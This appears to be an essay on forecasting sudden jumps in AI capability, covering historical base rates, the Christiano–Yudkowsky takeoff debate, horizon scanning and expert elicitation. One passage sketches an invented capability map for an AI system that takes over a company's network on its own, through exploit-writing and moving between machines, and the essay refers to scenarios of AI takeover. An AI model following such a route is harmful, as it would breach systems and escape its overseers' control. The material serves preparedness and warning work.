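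The transatlantic telegraph is the clearest example of a jump. Until 1858 messages crossed the Atlantic by ship, and the fastest ships had improved from about 11 knots in 1841 to 14 knots in 1856, or 0.21 knots a year. The first cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, but a 140-character message still travelled at an average of about 455 knots. That gain of 441 knots equals about 2,085 years of progress at the steamships' rate, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*. If the ships' speed had been growing by a steady percentage instead, the jump would still be about 200 years.

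The evidence for a large jump in bridge spans is weaker, because the size of the jump depends on the trend assumed. The longest span in the world grew from 577 feet in 1826 to 1,850 feet in 1929, about 12.4 feet a year. Two years later the George Washington Bridge opened in New York with a span of 3,501 feet. At the earlier rate, the extra 1,651 feet would have taken 134 years, so the bridge was 132 years early. If spans are instead assumed to grow by a constant percentage each year, it was only about 54 years early, a moderate jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* reports that neither trend fits the history well. It lists eight jumps of more than ten years, but only five of them remained jumps when the researchers tried other linear trends.

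### What the jumps had in common

Several jumps happened when a new technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. By then planes were about four times as fast as the best liners. The missile is an even better example, because an unpowered object has to travel at several thousand knots to get across at all. A forecaster who followed only the transatlantic record would have had no warning of the jump, but Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted it.

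Jumps also tended to come with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change of pace, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconduction, in which a material conducts electricity without resistance, had risen by 0.41 degrees a year. Physicists thought the leading theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. Then researchers tried a new family of ceramics, the record passed 90 kelvin in 1987, and progress continued at 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes of pace a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect fast progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate.

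Jumps were more common in measures that few people were trying to maximise. AI Impacts found 2.0 large jumps per trend in features of products, such as the size of a ship, and about 0.3 in everything else. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had none. Part of the difference could be because product features are easy to measure, so researchers are more likely to find jumps in them.

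The collection included only two trends in AI. The rating of the best chess program had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in deep learning, was not a jump of that size either, measured by its error rate in an image-labelling contest. The contest had only two years of earlier results, so AlexNet is weak evidence either way.

### How the data bias the base rate

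The biggest fault is in how AI Impacts chose the trends. The group collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, partly by offering a reward, and then studied those that looked promising and had data. This pushes the base rate up, and AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound. A smaller bias pushes the rate down, because the researchers studied many trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

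The choice of measure can raise or lower the estimated rate of jumps. By weight, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of trend if ships were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were on a curve that was already rising steeply. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* measured the ship's length instead and got about 40 years, since nobody built a longer ship until 1899. For the telegraph, AI Impacts somewhat arbitrarily chose a message length of 140 characters, but in 1858 a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of over ten years in the amount of information people could send multiplied by the distance. A forecaster therefore needs to choose the measure beforehand, because someone who picks it after the event can usually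 find a jump or avoid one.

Sparse old data can make jumps look more or less common than they were. If nobody recorded the intermediate steps, steady progress looks like a jump. This is probably why two obscure cotton gins from the 1700s appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend. But requiring a clear earlier trend excludes events such as the printing press, which may well have been real jumps. Pooling the years of every trend also lowers the estimated rate from 0.1% a year to about 0.02%, mainly because a few trends go back thousands of years with hardly any data. Most of the jumps came after 1800, so the higher figure is a better guide to modern technology.

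### Sempere's separate count

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecasting researcher Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He classed 12 of the jumps as big, equivalent to 24% of the 50 technologies. He then assumed that a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large and robust jump, leaving 4 out of 50, or 8%.

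To get a yearly rate, he measured how long the technologies with a big jump had taken to reach it, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The average was 88 years, which implies a chance of roughly 1% a year. Rounding 8% up to 10% and multiplying it by this 1% gives a 0.1% chance per year of a big jump in a technology about which the forecaster knows nothing else.

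This matches AI Impacts' figure but only weakly confirms it, because Sempere took the proportion of one third from AI Impacts' results and his judgements were quick and subjective. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the two studies shared seven cases that Sempere considered plausibly big, and that three of them had passed the stricter test. That suggests one third is too low. The researcher also noted that some of the 50 entries, such as robotics, are whole fields containing many technologies, so the rate for any single technology should be lower. Another reader rejected the exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight someone can find a smooth curve for almost anything, and asking whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs.

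### Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether AI is different

A base rate of jumps in past technologies is useful only if AI resembles those technologies. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, disagree about whether it does. Christiano made the case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, and the two later debated it in writing (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

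Christiano's argument is mainly economic. Before anyone can build an extremely capable system, someone can build a slightly worse one that will be worth nearly as much. Companies competing for that money will build it as soon as they can. They will also have found the easy improvements already, so the remaining progress has to come from many small steps. On this account, large jumps happen where few people have been trying, and computers improved so quickly at the board game Go around 2016 because DeepMind put a large team on a problem that had previously attracted little money. Christiano expected such jumps to become impossible in AI generally once the industry had spent trillions on research.

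Yudkowsky accepts that there is always a slightly worse system, but denies that its effects must be only slightly smaller. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron produces, on average, k new ones. If k is 0.999, a reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons has almost certainly died out after 10,000 rounds. In a nearly identical reactor where k is 1.001, it has grown about 22,000-fold. Likewise, the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but "they weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower". Yudkowsky's main example is human intelligence. Human brains differ fairly little from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans build spacecraft. A small change must therefore be able to produce many new abilities at once, and AI developers could come across a similar one.

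Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build spacecraft, and that one should expect sudden gains on a measure nobody was pursuing. Yudkowsky considers this an excuse for ignoring the most relevant case. He thinks the case still proves that such a sudden change exists, whatever evolution was selecting for.

They expected to observe different things:

- **In the economy:** Christiano expected world output to double over four years, which is growth of about 19% a year, before it ever doubled in one. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI suddenly took over, because regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier systems from having much effect.
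- **In particular skills:** Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and slow movement through the human range on many tasks. Yudkowsky expected various jumps in coding ability.
- **In AI research:** Christiano expected AI to double the speed of the field, then perhaps double it again six months later and again three months after that. Yudkowsky thought that the stage between mediocre and excellent self-improvement could last a month or less.

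The economic test is still unresolved. The acceleration in AI since 2024 does little to settle the disagreement, because Christiano also expected progress to speed up. Coding models went through many intermediate versions, as Christiano predicted, but Claude Mythos Preview's sudden gain in writing exploits looks more like Yudkowsky's reactor example. The historical record favours Christiano on measures of overall performance that many people were trying to improve, although it includes only six trends. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for narrow abilities that require several things to work at once.

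### From the record to a prior for one AI metric

Someone who wants a prior for a single AI metric over the next year should first write down the metric, the shape of its trend and the size of jump that would count. Two years of progress at once is a more sensible threshold than a century, which is too large to be useful. For a measure that doubles every year, a century of progress would mean multiplying by about 10^30, and even ten years would mean a factor of 1,024. In the discussion of Sempere's post, one reader calculated that even a secret AI project 10,000 times as expensive as any known one would have been less than four years ahead of the trend in training computation. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity benchmarks.

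The historical rates then need converting. One way is to assume that jumps supply the same share of progress in AI as they did in older technologies, but in smaller pieces. Let s be that share, J the size of a jump in years and p the chance of one per year. Over a long period, each year brings one year of ordinary progress plus, on average, pJ years from jumps. So s = pJ / (1 + pJ), which gives:

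p = s / ((1 − s) × J)

With s = 14% and J = 2, p is about 8%. That is probably too high, because AI Impacts looked for trends with jumps. About 32% of its trends had a large, robust jump, compared with an estimated 8% of Sempere's technologies. Dividing s by four roughly corrects for this and lowers p to about 2%.

| Method | Size of jump | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' average yearly rate | Over 100 years | 0.1% |
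| Sempere's guess for AI: 30% that it ever jumps, times 2% a year | Over 100 years | 0.6% |
| Share of progress, corrected for selection | 2 years | 2% |
| Share of progress, uncorrected | 2 years | 8% |

A reasonable starting estimate is 2%, though anything from 0.1% to 8% is defensible. The low end assumes that the yearly rate carries over unchanged even for smaller jumps. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI Impacts, 2018) gives some support to the low end, since it found no compelling reason to expect more large jumps in AI than in other technologies. The high end depends on the untested assumption that jumps in a fast-moving field are smaller but correspondingly more frequent. An estimate below 2% makes sense for a broad index that every major company is trying to raise, while something near 8% is more realistic for a new, narrow benchmark.

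Even if each metric is unlikely to jump, the chance that at least one will can be substantial. If a forecaster follows 20 metrics and each independently has a 2% chance of jumping in a given year, the probability that at least one jumps that year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The true figure is probably lower, because a single new model can raise many scores together, so the jumps aren't independent.

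## Scanning for early signs of new capabilities

Horizon scanning is meant to identify specific abilities that might emerge or improve suddenly, including ones that nobody measures yet. A base rate can't do this because it gives only the chance that an existing metric will jump, without identifying which one. Scanners look for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous evidence that something new may be coming, and decide which deserve a closer look.

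The management theorist Igor Ansoff popularized the idea in business. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), Ansoff pointed out that most of the firms caught by the oil crisis of the 1970s already had planning systems. Such systems need solid information, but by the time information about a shock is solid, little time is left to respond. Ansoff proposed matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal justifies small steps, such as finding out more, and larger commitments can wait until the signal is stronger. *Strategic issue management* (1980) contrasts this "real time" response with periodic planning. In AI, where leading companies now release models weeks apart, a yearly review would miss most of the important developments.

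People often use "horizon scanning" to mean routine tracking. *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on invasive species, criticises researchers who say they are scanning the horizon when they are gathering near-term information about known threats or surveying experts on hot topics. In AI, following the record on ARC-AGI-3 was tracking, while noticing the problem with its harness was closer to scanning.

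### The procedure

The best-documented scans come from conservation. William Sutherland of Cambridge University and a changing group of colleagues have run one every year since 2009. They use a version of Delphi, a method in which experts score items privately, discuss the scores and then score again. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2025) describes the seventeenth scan. The same steps work for AI with a few changes.

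1. **Set the scope.** Decide which field to cover, how far ahead to look and what counts as a serious effect. The conservation scan looks 5 to 10 years ahead. For AI, one year is more realistic, and the question might be "Which abilities could appear within a year that no current safety test would catch?"
2. **Choose sources.** The experts behind *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators* asked colleagues and searched social media, news, blogs, podcasts, official reports and recent papers. A scan of AI should add companies' system cards, code repositories and the forums where people compare prompts and harnesses, because some jumps need no new training run.
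3. **Collect signals.** Each of the 26 participants in the 2026 scan submitted two to five issues, and between them they consulted about 700 people. This produced 96 issues.
4. **Filter and score.** The organisers removed six issues as out of scope and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 88. Each participant privately scored all 88 from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and likely impact. The organisers then dropped issues that more than 55% of participants had already heard of, apart from one that participants argued to keep.
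5. **Discuss the disagreements.** The 35 issues that survived went to a workshop. Each participant had studied four or five that somebody else had submitted, so the proposer was never the only informed person in the room. They scored each issue again after discussing it, and the 15 with the best median ranks made the final list.
6. **Pass the list on.** Give each item to a named person who can do something about it, and set a date for looking at it again.

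People score carelessly when they get tired, so the organisers gave participants the list in one of three orders to keep the same items from always coming last. They also converted scores to ranks. If one person's scores run from 700 to 1,000 and another's from 1 to 400, averaging the raw numbers would make the first person's favourites look better than they are.

The wording of the issues also matters. The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) advises that an issue should be new, have a realistic chance of happening and be specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. Issues should also be about equally broad. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* explains that a topic like "regulation of bioengineering" includes many narrower ones and so tends to outscore them. In an AI scan, "agents become more autonomous"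 would probably score highly, but nobody would know what to do about it. An issue like "agents leave instructions for later copies of themselves in shared files" is more useful because a security team could start looking for it immediately.

AI has also begun to affect the scans. The conservation group found that participants had used generative AI to prepare two of the issues proposed for its 2026 scan. It examined both more strictly, and neither reached the final 15.

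### The record of expert scans

Expert scans are cheap. The conservation scan had an annual budget of £9,000 in 2019. They also seem to pick out a good share of real developments. *Ten Years On*, the group's review of its 2009 scan, judged that five of the 15 issues, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had since had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites a review of a long-term Delphi exercise in health care that was accurate on 14 of 18 issues.

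These figures are less impressive than they look, because neither includes the developments the scanners missed. They also don't show what happened to the issues the panels rejected, so the final lists may have done no better than a random draw from everything submitted.

Vague issues are even easier to count as successes. In 2016 the conservation group listed "artificial superintelligence", and ten years later its members wrote that this had developed rapidly. As evidence, they cited conservationists' use of AI for jobs such as identifying species and processing recordings, which is useful but is not superintelligence.

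Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) defends scanning differently, on the grounds that it is meant to improve preparedness rather than accuracy. That defence is reasonable only if somebody acts on the scan, which is why the last step of the procedure matters so much.

### Finding new fields in publication data

Software can search far more text than a panel of experts can. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* notes that automated systems cover a field systematically but depend on well-chosen keywords and need people to filter the results, while experts know about things that are not yet online and can notice an idea before it has a name.

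To search for emerging technologies automatically, researchers first need to define them. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, give five attributes:

- radical novelty
- relatively fast growth
- coherence, meaning that the technology holds together as a recognisable thing over time
- prominent impact
- uncertainty and ambiguity

Growth and coherence are the easiest attributes to measure, by counting papers and checking whether they keep citing one another. Decision-makers care most about impact, but while a technology is emerging, most of its impact is still in the future.

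The most ambitious attempt was FUSE, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2017. IARPA's *FUSE* states the programme's hypothesis that technologies leave traces in papers and patents as they emerge. The programme aimed to find these traces automatically, in every field and in English and Chinese, and to warn analysts two to five years ahead. AFCEA's *Decoding the Future for National Security* quotes Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, on what the software looked for. One sign was a sudden rise in citations to a small group of papers, followed by a cluster of scientists building on them. Another was that authors stopped spelling out an acronym, which suggests that their readers already knew it.

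FUSE produced useful indicators, but its managers struggled to measure success. They tried comparing the software's rankings with experts' opinions, and its chosen terms with later usage. Small counts made growth rates unreliable, and information from after the forecast date leaked into the data. They eventually borrowed a standard from weather forecasting. Good three-day forecasts of major storms are right about one time in three and miss about half of the storms. The score is hits divided by the total of hits, false alarms and misses, so one hit, two false alarms and one miss give 25%.

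FUSE's founding manager later helped test a method against that standard. In *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) sorted tens of millions of papers into roughly 100,000 topics by their citations. They scored each topic on how recently its share of all publications had peaked, how new its papers were, whether its references were getting newer, and how many of its papers were in leading journals. They aimed to predict which topics would increase their share of publications by at least 8% a year for three years.

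Computing was one of the fields where the method worked best. Of 3,261 computing topics in 2014, 172 went on to grow that fast. The method flagged about 258 topics, of which 111 surged and 147 were false alarms, and it missed 61 real surges. Its score was 35%, well above the standard. The test slightly favoured the method, because the researchers used the true number of surges to decide how many topics to flag and chose the weights partly from the same year's results. The choice of weights probably made little difference, since there were only four weights and over 160,000 cases.

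In medicine, *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* (Arabi and Hutchins, 2026) reports even longer warnings. Using only publications, its model identified the research behind 80% of a set of approved drugs in advance, and 65% at least eight years before approval. However, the model's accuracy of 0.84 was measured on samples with equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful topics. If it catches 84% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, and only one topic in a hundred leads to a drug, about 95% of its alarms will be false.

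Publication data have a more basic weakness for anticipating sudden gains in AI, because they measure which topics researchers are moving into rather than what systems can do. The ten AI topics that Klavans and colleagues rated most likely to surge after 2018 included image captioning, word embedding and image-generating networks, but none was about large language models. Klavans and colleagues also advise against using such methods to forecast less than two years ahead, because papers take time to appear, but the whole rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores took less than eight months. AI companies also do much of their most important work without publishing it.

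### Canaries: capabilities that unlock others

Another approach begins with the dangerous capability and works backwards. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, named it after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. It has three steps:

1. Experts list the milestones on the way to the capability. It helps to ask about things they know first-hand, such as the limits of the methods they use every day, and turn each limit into a milestone.
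2. The experts draw a map in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B.
3. They pick out the canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks that everything later has to pass through.

Here is a small invented map for an AI system that takes over a company's network unaided. The last column counts everything that follows from each capability, directly or indirectly.

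| Capability | Directly unlocks | Later capabilities in total |
|---|---|---|
| Notices and fixes its own mistakes | Writing exploits; working alone for hours | 4 |
| Understands unfamiliar code | Finding flaws | 3 |
| Finds flaws | Writing exploits | 2 |
| Works alone for hours | Moving between machines | 2 |
| Writes exploits | Taking over the network | 1 |
| Moves between machines | Taking over the network | 1 |

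The ability to notice and fix mistakes is an early warning sign of hacking capability in AI systems. It isn't specific to hacking, so a team that tested only hacking skills would not track it. Writing exploits is probably not a bottleneck for attacks, though it looks like one, because an attacker with a stolen password may not need an exploit.

The map is also sensitive to small changes. If an expert points out that understanding unfamiliar code also helps a system move between machines, the map gains one arrow. Understanding code then also leads to four later capabilities, and the map has two canaries. Such a map is also much easier to draw after Claude Mythos Preview than it would have been before.

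Cremer and Whittlestone drew a larger map of the route to human-level AI. They took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts and used their own judgement to draw the arrows between them. As an illustration, they proposed three candidate canaries, or early warning signs: representations that keep concepts separate and let a system combine them freely, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things it cannot observe, such as intentions. These canaries would be hard to score now because they described the abilities without giving a test result that would count as reaching them. Attaching a test to each canary would make the method easier to use today.

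They also acknowledge that reaching a canary could lead to the next capabilities too quickly for anyone to prepare, and that a good map could help developers by showing them what to work on. The method works only if somebody has already thought of the dangerous capability, so it complements open-ended scanning rather than replacing it.

### A full example: METR's scan of discoveries

In August 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published a scan that looked for the effects of new capabilities rather than their causes. METR wanted to find out whether the world had started to make discoveries faster. It collected every dated series of public discoveries it could find and looked for a change in slope around January 2026, which it chose as a point when the effects of AI might become visible. It counted all discoveries, whoever made them, because people do not always say when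 AI helped.

The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities. The last column of the table compares this year's count, scaled to a full year, with the count for 2025.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | In 2026 so far | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | × 11 |
| curl (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | × 8 |
| Firefox (browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | × 2.8 |
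| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | × 2.5 |

METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, and people or companies connected with AI had reported another nine. Only 1.3% of the Microsoft flaws carried any mention of AI. The increase was smaller among the more serious flaws, and smaller still among flaws that attackers are known to have used. By one count, those rose 10% in the first half of the year while disclosures rose 45%, although evidence of an attack can take months to appear.

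The signal was weaker in mathematics. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the preprint site arXiv in July, compared with 377 in January, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. METR also checked famous lists of open problems and found three problems that AI had helped to solve in 2026. It concluded, on weak evidence, that mathematics had probably accelerated.

The scan showed no clear change in the seven algorithm series it covered, which included the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware, the speed of a commercial optimisation program and the time needed to train a small language model. AI had contributed to two of the seven, but neither had sped up nearly as much as vulnerability disclosures.

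METR acknowledges several weaknesses in its analysis. AI agents collected and analysed all the data, and although staff checked the results, they expect that some mistakes remain. The rise in reported software flaws may be partly due to increased spending on finding them. Microsoft's dates show when it fixed and disclosed a flaw rather than when someone found it, and the dates for Paul Erdős's mathematical problems are even rougher. The flat line for algorithms may also be misleading, because AI companies have good reason to keep faster training methods secret.

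The timing of a scan matters as much as its sources. Two months earlier, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) had analysed papers posted to the same preprint site and found little acceleration outside AI research. Papers contained no more theorems than before, and errors in proofs had, if anything, become more common in 2025. Because the analysis relied mostly on data up to 2025, it could hardly have detected a doubling that took place between January and July 2026.

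### What the scan missed in mathematics

Within three months, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved the Riemann hypothesis. METR had been right about the direction of progress in mathematics, but nothing in its summary suggested results of that size.

Part of the reason is that it counted rare events. One of its lists has 100 problems chosen by the mathematician Ben Green. Researchers solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year, and had solved or partly solved three more by early August 2026. At the old rate, three or more in seven months would happen by chance about one time in ten, so the count alone was weak evidence of a faster rate. The Riemann hypothesis was on three of the other lists, but METR considered two of those too sparse to be informative. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was on none of the lists. Its refutation was also a new algorithm,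 but it would not have changed any of the seven series of algorithms either.

A better clue was the difficulty of the hardest problem that AI had solved. One of the three solutions was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Stephen Smale had put on the same list of problems for the 21st century as the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge had found the counterexample with Claude, and went on to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November with the same family of models. In a tally of solved problems, the counterexample counted the same as any other, but a panel scoring signals for novelty and impact would probably have ranked it near the top.

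This is partly hindsight. A counterexample can be short and easy to check, so it was reasonable to doubt that the same approach would lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bolder predictions based on the summer's evidence could also be wrong. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who in August expected AI to have solved about 99% of current mathematical questions by the end of the year. With less than a month left, that estimate looks far too high.

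### How much a sign should change the forecast

When jumps are rare, most alarms are false, as the earlier example of quarterly alarms showed. The same arithmetic gives the amount by which a single sign should move a forecast. Suppose that 5% of the developments on a watch list will lead to a jump, and that a certain sign appears in 70% of those cases but also in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 developments, 35 of the 50 that lead to a jump will show the sign, and so will 95 of the other 950. The chance that a development with the sign leads to a jump is therefore

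35 / (35 + 95) = 27%

The sign has raised the probability more than fivefold. If the base rate is 2%, as in the starting estimate for a single AI metric, the same sign raises the probability to only 12.5%. Not seeing the sign lowers a 5% probability to about 1.7%.

Cutting false alarms usually helps more than catching more true cases. If the sign appeared in 90% of true cases instead of 70%, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 27% to 32%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% instead would raise it to 42%. In the study by Klavans and colleagues, the numbers for computing topics were close to these. About 5.3% of the topics surged, and the method flagged 65% of those and 4.8% of the rest, so 43% of its alarms were correct.

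A second sign of the same strength would raise the probability from 27% to 72%, but only if it is independent of the first. Three news stories about the same model count as one sign. Rises in OpenSSL and curl disclosures also count as one sign if a single security company searched both with the same system.

Whether a 27% probability is high enough to act on depends on the response. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of harm in the event of a jump, it is worth taking at any probability above 10%. Rerunning a set of safety tests is easily worth it at 27%, while delaying a product for six months may not be. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend a low threshold for calling something a canary, because they think it is better to spend slightly too much on monitoring than to miss a major change. That reasoning is sound for monitoring but weaker for expensive measures.

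### The objection that there is no fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that advanced AI will have no equivalent of a fire alarm. He cited a well-known psychology experiment in which most people who were alone in a room that filled with smoke went to report it, but most stayed when two other people in the room ignored the smoke. In his view, a fire alarm is valuable mainly because it lets everyone leave without looking foolish. With advanced AI, he expects that each new result will be open to interpretation, respected experts will go on saying that the real danger is decades away, and nobody will want to be the first to react.

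The best reply is to set warning thresholds, which specify in advance both the sign and the response to it. For the small map above, an entry might read: "If a model corrects at least half of the errors we plant in a 100-step task, the head of security will rerun all hacking tests within two weeks, with ten times the usual computing budget." Nobody then has to decide whether the result is alarming. Similarly, a rule written in January 2026 to act once OpenSSL disclosures reached 18, three times the 2025 total, would have triggered action by early August at the latest.

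appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) does something similar for European governments. It gives a 5% chance that AI progress will level off over the next 36 months, 50% that it will continue at its present pace and 45% that it will accelerate, and links 33 measures to these outcomes. Some are worth taking in any case, while others are for particular outcomes. Oddly, it puts mechanisms for responding quickly to unexpected jumps in the group needed only if progress accelerates. Governments would have to build those mechanisms beforehand for them to be any use.

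This only partly answers Yudkowsky. A company or ministry can commit itself in advance, but most of the people whose reaction matters will not have agreed to anything. Those who did agree can still argue about whether the condition has been met, as they could have over the two ARC-AGI-3 setups. An agreement also covers only the signs someone thought of beforehand. Still, one organisation can act on its own rule without waiting for others to agree, which is enough when the response is as modest as rerunning tests.

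### What scenario exercises add

Scans produce separate items, and it is often unclear what several of them would mean together. Scenario exercises combine these items into consistent stories, which helps people see which responses would work in different futures.

For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, researchers at the think tank Centre for Future Generations began in August 2024 with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI. They cut these to nine, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether powerful models are free to download. They treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 (2^9) combinations, and ruled out those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they assumed that the United States and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI could automate AI research, which alone removed 128 combinations. They grouped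 the rest into about ten stories and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts.

They decided not to give the scenarios probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasts. Filtering out combinations that look implausible to the organisers may also remove the surprises that a scan is meant to find. One factor they left out of the final nine was a leap to superintelligence in less than a month, because they thought its main effect would be to make misaligned AI more likely.

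The most useful thing a scanning team can take from a scenario is a list of early events that would distinguish it from other scenarios. For example, if AI were speeding up AI research, the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard might start to fall faster. METR already tracks this training time, and as of August it could not tell whether the rate of decline had changed.

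## Asking experts and forecasters about possible jumps

After a scan finds a possible jump, someone has to estimate how likely it is. The base rate provides a starting estimate, which a panel can then adjust using evidence that no data series contains, such as a researcher's sense of how close a new training method is to working.

For example, METR tracks the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. If the record time halved every year, a rate assumed here for illustration, ordinary progress would cut it to 50% of its present value by the end of 2027. A jump worth two extra years of progress would cut it to 12.5% by the same date. The panel's job is to estimate how likely the second outcome is.

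### Choosing the panel

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) is a procedure for expert panels that grew out of Australian biosecurity work. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 people, since accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12. They warn that age, experience and publications are poor guides to who will judge well. Past performance on similar questions is the best guide, but organisers rarely have a record of it. Hemming and colleagues therefore advise inviting anyone who can understand the questions, and working hard to get a varied group.

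For the training-time question, that might mean people who train small models, a chip engineer, an economist and a few superforecasters. The superforecasters have no special knowledge of AI. They earned the title through very accurate forecasts, most of them by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by IARPA. Unlike many specialists, they are used to putting numbers on uncertain events.

The people who decline to take part also affect the result. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, point out that those eager to take part may hold stronger views than the rest, and suggest recording why others refuse. Response rates differed between groups in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that people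 working at top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered.

The institute corrected for this by giving more weight to the under-represented groups, and the main results barely changed. That is more reassuring about the second imbalance than about the laboratories, because weighting only multiplies the answers of staff who did respond. If the people who know about an unreleased method did not respond, weighting cannot supply the missing information.

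### Writing a question that can be settled

"Will AI research speed up sharply?" is too vague a question, because two people can give opposite answers and both later claim to have been right. A better version is "On 31 December 2027, will the record training time on this leaderboard be below 12.5% of the record on 31 December 2026, on the same hardware?" The question should also say what happens if the leaderboard closes or changes its rules, and who settles disputes. Hemming and colleagues advise having at least two outside specialists check a draft of the question.

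Even careful organisers make mistakes in asking questions and reporting the answers. LEAP had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because so many respondents misread it. Its question about general progress described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick each one as the best match. The institute first presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of that scenario, although respondents had been asked for a share of the panel.

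The probability of rapid progress differs from the share of the panel expected to say "rapid". Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 15% to say so if it doesn't. The panellist should answer 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%, which is more than twice their own probability of rapid progress. The institute changed its wording after readers complained. Murphy agreed that the results needed the "best matching" qualification, and added that the question was not designed to capture extreme possibilities. The 23% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of a jump.

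Organisers also have to decide how much background to give respondents. LEAP shows them the historical figures for each question. Hemming and colleagues would hold such material back until after the first round, because people anchor on any number they see. The risk is clear in LEAP's question about the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, where respondents saw a current figure of 2% but a newer version of the same research implied about 4%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, and nobody knows what the forecast would have been with the newer figure. Answers that just extend the trend are especially unhelpful for a question about a jump, so it is better to leave the trend line for the discussion.

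### Asking for the whole range

Asking panellists only for a single best guess doesn't show how likely they think a jump is. Two panellists may both expect the training record to halve, while one gives a 1% chance to the jump and the other 15%.

The IDEA protocol asks four things about any quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and how confident the person is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the two limits. The limits come first so that people think about extremes before they have settled on a number. An analyst then stretches or shrinks everyone's range to the same level of confidence. If B is the best guess, L the lower limit, C the stated confidence and S the standard level, the new lower limit is

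B − (B − L) × S/C

If someone gives a range of 35% to 60%, with a best guess of 50% and 60% confidence in the range, stretching it linearly to 90% confidence moves the lower limit to 50 − 15 × 90/60 = 27.5% and the upper limit to 65%. This puts everyone's answers on the same scale for the discussion, but the method is too crude to show how much probability the person puts on a result below 12.5%.

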